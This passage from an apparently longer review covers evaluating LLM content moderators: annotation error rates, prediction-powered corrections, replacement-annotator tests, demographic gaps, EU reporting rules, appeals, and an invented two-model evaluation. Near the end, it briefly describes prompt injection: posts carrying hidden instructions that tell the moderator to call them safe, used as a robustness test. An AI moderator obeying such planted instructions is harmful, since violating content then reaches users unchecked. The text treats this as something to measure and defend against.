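The overall risk is the average of the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference. With GPT-4o's labels, a researcher would be wrong about 26 percent of the time if no difference existed and 36 percent of the time if one did, an overall risk of about 31 percent. The overall risk with random labels is 53 percent, so the best models avoided only about two-fifths of the errors that random labels would cause.

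The study compares the models with random labels, not with a second team of annotators. A second team would also reach different conclusions in some cases, particularly for results near the usual significance threshold of 0.05, where the models' error rates approached 70 percent. So replacing people does not account for all of the 31 percent. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better, since the more capable models in the study had lower risks.

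Accurate labels only partly protected against wrong conclusions. In one task, labels with an F1 of 93 percent still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when a model's few errors fall mostly in one of the two groups being compared, as in the example of the two communities.

Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much human annotators agreed on a task and how often model labels led to wrong conclusions. They infer that high human agreement doesn't justify automating a task. That seems right, but the study provides little evidence on whether low agreement makes wrong conclusions more common. The researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, after which agreement was perfect in all but about five of the tasks with a known figure, so the data largely lacked the contested posts that cause the most trouble in moderation.

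Careful prompting helped little. Whether a prompt included examples or detailed instructions accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation the researchers could explain. This analysis may understate the benefit of a good prompt, because the prompt can raise accuracy, which the researchers counted separately.

Changing the prompt or the model could easily change an individual result. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. No style of prompt reliably prevented these false positives, and a researcher who tried enough prompts could support almost any conclusion. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model and prompts before the analysis and reporting every combination tested.

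### Correcting a total with a human sample

If the goal is a total or an average, researchers can correct it without finding out which individual labels are wrong. People label a random sample of the posts, and the researchers adjust the model's overall figure by the average difference between human and model labels on that sample. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, build on this method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference. With a flag counted as 1 and no flag as 0,

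corrected share = mean model label on all posts + mean of (human label − model label) on the audited sample.

Suppose a model flags 35 percent of all posts. On the audited sample, people flag 24 percent and the model flags 33 percent. The model flags 9 points too many there, so the corrected share of all posts is 35 − 9, or 26 percent.

The model flagged 33 percent of the sample but 35 percent of all posts, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few of the posts that the model flags. The formula therefore adds the two-point difference to the 24 percent from the sample.

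How much this helps depends on how often the model and people disagree about individual posts. Suppose that in a sample of 500 posts, the model alone flags 11 percent and people alone flag 2 percent. The corrected figure then has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, compared with 3.7 points for the human labels alone. Reaching the same precision without the model would take about 750 human-labelled posts. If the two shares were 20 and 11 percent, the average difference would still be 9 points, but the margin would grow to 4.8 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone. Some versions of the method therefore weight the model's labels, and the weight can be close to zero when the model is poor.

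The sample that people check has to be random. If they check only flagged posts, they will find false alarms but no misses. A simple random sample is inefficient when harm is rare. At the prevalence Meta reports for violent content on Facebook, 1,000 posts would contain only about two violations. Auditors can oversample flagged posts if they know each post's chance of selection and weight the post by the inverse of that chance. A post with a 1 in 100 chance then counts ten times as much as a post with a 1 in 10 chance.

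The same formula can correct a moderator's accuracy score. Suppose a moderator matches model-written labels on 90 percent of all posts. On the audited sample, it matches the model-written labels on 91 percent of posts and the human labels on 82 percent. Its corrected accuracy is 90 + (82 − 91), or 81 percent. The formula can't correct training data, because a classifier learns from individual labels and the formula doesn't identify which of them are wrong.

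Baumann and colleagues tested two corrections of this kind. Without correction, mixing human and model labels produced false differences 30 to 38 percent of the time. The better correction reduced this to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels, but corrections also missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With only 100 human labels, an accurate margin of error is wide, so many real differences are too small to detect.

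On average, the researchers did best when they collected 1,000 human labels and ignored the models, though the overall risk was still about 20 percent. A modest human sample can therefore be more useful than a very large number of model labels for a simple comparison between two groups.

### Testing a model as a replacement annotator

Calderon and colleagues instead ask whether a model is as good as one more annotator from the same pool. Their alternative annotator test needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items.

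1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each post, compare how well the model and the absent annotator match the remaining annotators.
3. Calculate the share of posts on which the model does at least as well as the absent annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, which allows for the lower cost of model labels. The margin is 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.
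5. Repeat this for every annotator. After a correction for running several tests, the model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 posts the model does better than one annotator 15 times, the annotator does better 12 times, and they tie 73 times. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.88 and the annotator's is 0.85. With a margin of 0.1, the model's share has to be significantly above 0.75, and it is.

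On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the test with at least one prompt, but none of the ten datasets was about content moderation. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible score. A model can therefore score better by leaving out minority views, which majority voting already removes from gold labels. The paper suggests a modified version of the test for subjective tasks.

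*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people labelled different posts. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per post, swaps one for the model's, and measures how far agreement falls. It allows disagreement to grow by at most a tenth. For example, if Krippendorff's alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and can rise to 0.44, so alpha can fall no lower than 0.56.

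Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each pairing. The models included recent ones from OpenAI and Google. No model passed on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus with the default prompt.

Passing the test means little if human annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Passing also doesn't guarantee that a model's labels are safe for every use. Baumann and colleagues found that researchers could still draw wrong conclusions when they compared groups of texts using labels from models that did well on the original test.

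### Correcting for several groups

A correction based on everyone's average can hide errors about particular groups. The adapted test has the same limitation. Omar and colleagues applied it to a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and four models passed when they pooled all annotators. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one of the four passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

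Mehrotra and colleagues extend the correction formula by estimating a separate average for each group. They start with a random sample of human labels and train a simple program to predict, from annotators' demographics, where the model's errors are largest. They then collect more labels from the groups with the largest predicted errors, and weight the results to correct for this oversampling.

A test of the method used 1,000 offensiveness ratings from the POPQUORN dataset, with 200 human labels available for each correction. The table shows the average error in percentage points for GPT-5.2.

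| Method | Age 18–34 | Age 35–49 | Age 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, plain prompt | 14.1 | 18.4 | 27.9 |
| Model, demographic persona | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Model, with labelled examples | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 |
| Correction, random sample | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Correction, extra labels where errors are large | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Both corrections did much better than every prompt for people aged 50 and over, the group that the model's labels fitted worst. Asking the model to adopt a demographic persona barely helped, which fits the earlier evidence on demographic prompts. The extra labels lowered the error for the oldest group by only 0.4 points over 20 trials and raised it for the other two groups.

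The comparison also leaves out the simple average of the 200 human labels. Those labels are a fifth of the ratings that define the correct answer, so their average might have been close to it without the model. On this evidence, a platform that wants to know how different groups see its content should first sample enough people from each group.

All these methods correct a model's labels towards those of the people who labelled the sample. In the worked example, people flagged 24 percent of the audited posts, and the corrected share was 26 percent. A panel that flagged 31 percent of the same posts would have given a corrected share of 33 percent. The margin of error doesn't cover this difference, because it accounts only for random variation in which posts were sampled. The replacement tests depend on the panel too, and Omar and colleagues note that theirs can't detect errors that a model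 shares with the annotators.

By default, models match some groups' judgements better than others', and a panel drawn mostly from those groups would leave much of that bias in place. A platform that wants to know how often posts break its policy should sample people trained in the policy. If it wants to know how much of its content users find hateful, it should sample its users, including those the posts attack.

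## What should an evaluation of a moderator report?

Readers can learn little from an accuracy figure unless they also know who labelled the test posts, how the evaluator chose those posts and which errors the moderator made. European law requires platforms to publish some of this information, and campaigners have asked for more, but neither sets out how to run the test.

### What European law requires

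The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from most small ones, to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the template that platforms have had to use since July 2025. The template has rows for accuracy, precision and recall, which platforms fill in separately for each moderation system. The largest platforms also break the figures down by official EU language and report every six months instead of every year.

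Platforms describe the method in a template field of at most 5,000 characters. In the same field, they should explain "where possible" how errors vary between groups, such as demographic categories. The template mentions the false-alarm rate only in a list of further indicators that a platform may discuss. A platform can therefore complete the template without publishing a false-alarm rate or comparing groups.

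The template is also unclear about which posts to test, because it requires the three measures "for automatically removed content". On removed posts alone, accuracy equals precision, and recall is always 100 percent because the sample contains no violating posts that the moderator left up.

Before the template existed, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) argued that the law's "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. The template now names both, but Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that it still doesn't define accuracy. They note that a platform could count every decision that nobody successfully appealed as correct. This figure takes almost no work to calculate, and the platform could raise it by rejecting more appeals.

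### Recommendations from the Oversight Board and the EFF

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened a research project on 1 October to produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board invited comments on how to test and audit LLM moderators, when to pass cases to people, how to handle appeals, and how well models moderate in languages with little training data. The Board will also draw on confidential early access to Meta's system, so outsiders may be unable to check what it concludes from that access.

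In one of the comments, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that tracks online antisemitism, raised the problem of inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings. An ordinary miss rate can hide this problem. If a moderator misses 10 of 100 harmful posts, but those 10 get half of all the views, its miss rate is 10 percent by posts and 50 percent by views. An evaluation should report both figures. The EU template already requires some measure of how often users see violating content.

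York and McSherry (2026) made eight recommendations in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written in July for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. They want automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, and people to decide appeals. They also want companies to regularly audit their systems and vendors for bias, paying particular attention to marginalised communities, conflict zones and languages with few resources. They don't specify how large an audit should be or what gap between groups would be too wide.

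An audit has to state its denominators, as one of their own figures shows. They write that, according to leaked documents, Meta's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This could mean that the filters deleted 77 percent of all nonviolent Arabic content, or that 77 percent of the Arabic content they deleted was nonviolent. The second reading is far more plausible, but the wording fits the first one better.

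### Easy and hard cases

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that accuracy is the wrong main goal. Platforms decide what billions of people may say without having been elected to do so, and Huang thinks they should be judged by legitimacy, meaning whether users have good reason to accept their decisions. What this requires depends on whether a case is easy or hard. Most cases are easy, with a clear answer under the rules. A case can be hard for any of these reasons:

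- The context is unclear. "Cheesehead" is a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, but a Dutch reader may recognise a wartime slur.
- The rule is vague. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for banning "praise" and "support" of dangerous people without giving examples of either.
- Two rules or values conflict. Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack because it bans child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance.
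- The rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. Facebook removed a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot". The Board found that this followed the rule but went against the company's stated values.

Huang wants easy cases decided accurately, quickly and openly, with errors spread fairly. An accuracy of 99.99 percent would still be worrying if most of the remaining errors affected LGBTQ people. In hard cases people may never agree on the right answer, so Huang would judge the platform by the reasons it gives and by whether users can take part, for instance by commenting or appealing. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) adopts the same division between easy and hard cases, and has models supply reasons to human experts in the hard ones.

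Separating hard cases from the rest fits the evidence that annotators still disagree on some cases even with detailed guidelines. But a platform that decides for itself which cases are hard could excuse any embarrassing error by calling the case hard afterwards. Good reasons are also weak evidence of a good decision, because a model's reasons can change while its verdict stays the same, and because reviewers tend to accept a model's suggestions. Some errors can be measured even in hard cases, such as when a model gives opposite verdicts on the same borderline joke about two equally protected groups.

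### What outsiders can check

One could reply to Huang that accuracy is the only figure most outsiders can check. A journalist or regulator with a list of verdicts and labels can recompute it in minutes, but has no comparable way to check whether an explanation was fair.

The reply is right that legitimacy is harder to measure, but that is not a reason to prefer accuracy to other error rates. Anyone who has the list can calculate the miss rate and false-alarm rate from the same rows, and can compare groups if the list records them. When a company keeps the list private, as Meta does, outsiders can't check its accuracy either. The reply's argument therefore supports publishing the counts more than publishing accuracy.

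Appeals offer another check, which doesn't require a test set. When a platform reverses a removal without new evidence or a change in its standard, it admits that the removal was wrong. The number of these reversals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, even if few users appeal. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform commits to wrongly removing no more than 3 percent of what it removes. If it makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7 percent, it has exceeded that limit. Some reversals may not be admissions of error, for example because users supplied new evidence, but the platform would still be over the limit unless these made up more than 36 percent of the reversals. Similarly, the number of violations that a platform removes only after users report them is a minimum for the number it missed.

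The check can show that a platform missed its target, but not that it met it, because users who don't appeal leave no record. It also can't show discrimination. The paper is purely theoretical, and EU law doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance. There are enough records to be useful, though. According to Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues, users contested about 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them.

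### Gaps in the evidence on deployed systems

Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 49 sources, including benchmarks, surveys and working systems. Fourteen concerned moderation and abuse, and only four of those gave evidence about efficiency or running costs. None of the 18 sources on fraud reported the time or cost per decision, or whether the model was calibrated. Gabani found no study of the design or outcomes of appeals against model-assisted moderation. Only one source, about fraud, focused on drift, the change in a system's performance as the material it judges changes.

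One moderation study measured an effect on users. In a live experiment, a livestreaming service reduced views of unwanted streams by 6 to 8 percent by using a small classifier trained from a larger model.

Gabani proposes that anyone deploying a model should report at least how fast it must answer, what each decision costs, what action its verdict triggers, whether evidence supports its stated reasons, and how it responds to deliberate attack. Attacks are a risk because a post can contain instructions addressed to the moderator. Gabani cites a competition in which hidden instructions worked at least some of the time on each of 13 leading models, with success rates of 0.5 to 8.5 percent per attempt. At 8.5 percent, eight independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. The competition tested AI agents, so the rates for moderators may differ.

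Gabani classified the sources alone and stopped adding new ones to the count in May 2026. Companies also withhold details that could help offenders, so they may have made some of the missing measurements without publishing them.

### An invented evaluation: the rule and the sample

Suppose a company hosts discussion forums for other organisations. The forums share a rule on hate speech and receive a million posts a month. The company wants to let its clients choose between two moderator models, A and B. Both return only a verdict, so clients can't adjust the cut-off.

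The evaluator first fixes the wording of the rule, which forbids attacks on people for their ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Three reviewers trained in the policy then label each test post without seeing the models' verdicts. They judge whether the post breaks the rule, not whether it offends them. A post counts as easy if all three agree and hard if they split. A senior panel that includes people from the protected groups decides the hard posts and records its reasons. The evaluator keeps all the votes, and sets these definitions before the test so that nobody can change the definitions to excuse an error.

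Both models then judge a month of live posts without acting on them. The evaluator can afford to label 8,000 posts. Only about 80 posts in a random sample of that size would break the rule, so the evaluator first sorts the million posts by the models' verdicts and then samples from each category.

| Verdicts | Posts | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 5,000 | 1,000 | 960 | 4,800 |
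| Only A flags | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Only B flags | 20,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Neither flags | 974,000 | 5,000 | 8 | 1,560 |

Scaling each sample up to its whole category gives the results below, with an estimated total of about 9,960 violations, or 1 percent of posts.

| | Model A | Model B | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags | 600 | 17,200 | 0 |
| Misses | 4,560 | 2,160 | 9,960 |
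| Accuracy | 99.5% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 90% | 31% | undefined |
| False-alarm rate | 0.06% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Miss rate | 46% | 22% | 100% |

The miss rates are imprecise because they depend on the eight violations that the reviewers found among posts neither model flagged. Allowing for chance in that sample, A's miss rate could be from 40 to 53 percent and B's from 14 to 32 percent. The difference in how many violations the models catch is more certain, because posts that both missed don't affect it. B catches about 2,400 more than A, with a margin of error of about 430.

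### Testing groups, wordings and personas

Most posts don't mention a protected group, which keeps the overall false-alarm rates low. On benign posts that do mention one, B's rate is much higher and may differ between groups. The evaluator wants to be able to distinguish a rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent, using the usual statistical standards. A significance level of 5 percent means a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. A power of 80 percent means an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The number of benign posts needed from each group is

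n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve for these standards. Here that is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 posts.

Detecting smaller gaps takes far more posts, about 3,840 per group to distinguish 10 percent from 12 percent. Testing many groups also increases the risk of a false finding. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that 20 independent tests, each with a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm, have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. With four groups, the evaluator has six pairs to compare. Dividing the 5 percent significance level by six, a standard correction, raises the requirement for the original, larger gap to about 1,050 posts per group.

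With that many posts, B's false-alarm rate is 15 percent for posts about gay people and 10 percent for posts about women, Black people and Muslims. A's is below 1 percent for every group.

Miss rates are harder to compare because violations are rare. Distinguishing a 20 percent miss rate from a 30 percent one takes about 290 violations per group, and the evaluator would have to label more than 29,000 randomly sampled posts to find that many attacks on a single group. The evaluator therefore runs a swap test on 300 posts that reviewers had removed, after checking that each new version still breaks the rule. A misses 55 percent of the versions about women and about 42 percent of the others. B's miss rates differ by no more than 3 points between groups.

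Next, the evaluator runs three equivalent wordings of the prompt. Switching between two wordings changes the verdict on about 1,000 posts a month for A and 5,000 for B, beyond the variation between identical runs. That is about a sixth of A's flags and a fifth of B's. The company's draft prompt also described the model as a friendly forum host. With that sentence, B flagged 3,000 more posts, most of them wrongly. The rule doesn't call for a persona, so the company deletes the sentence, and all the results above come from the prompt without it. Finally, the evaluator takes 200 violating posts, adds a line to each telling the moderator to call it safe, and reports how many verdicts change.

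### Human review and appeal

Clients can have people review every flag or let the software act on its own. At a minute per post, reviewing B's flags would take about 420 hours a month and reviewing A's about 100. For clients that choose automatic removal, the company reruns each flagged post with the other two wordings and sends it to a person if the verdicts differ. This won't catch errors that all three wordings produce, so every user whose post is removed can appeal to a person and add context, such as that they belong to the group targeted by the slur they used.

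The company states in advance what share of wrong removals it will accept, then publishes the numbers of removals, appeals and reversals for each group. Groups that rarely appeal get less protection from this check, and the appeal counts show which groups these are. The company repeats the evaluation on new posts every three months and whenever the model or the rule changes.

### One set of results, two choices

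A network of support forums for teenagers has people review every flag. A false flag there delays a post and takes a minute of a reviewer's time, but a missed attack may stay in front of a vulnerable teenager. The network considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false flag. By that measure, A's errors are equivalent to about 92,000 false flags a month and B's to about 60,000, so the network chooses B.

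A political news site has few reviewers and keeps them for appeals, so it deletes flagged comments automatically. It considers a miss only twice as bad as deleting a legitimate comment. On that scale, the weighted error total is about 9,700 for A, about 21,500 for B, and about 19,900 for flagging nothing. The site chooses A, and would rather have no moderator than B.

The two organisations accept the same figures but choose differently because B is better only if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false flag. That threshold depends on how common violations are. If only 0.2 percent of posts on the teenagers' forums broke the rule and the error rates stayed the same, the threshold would be about 35, and the network should choose A. Each client therefore needs to measure the share of violations on its own forums before it relies on the company's totals.

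The totals also leave out differences between groups. B would delay more harmless posts about gay people, possibly including posts by gay teenagers looking for support, so the network might have its reviewers check those posts first. With A, the news site would leave up more than half of the attacks on women, which it may find unacceptable even though A has the lower total.
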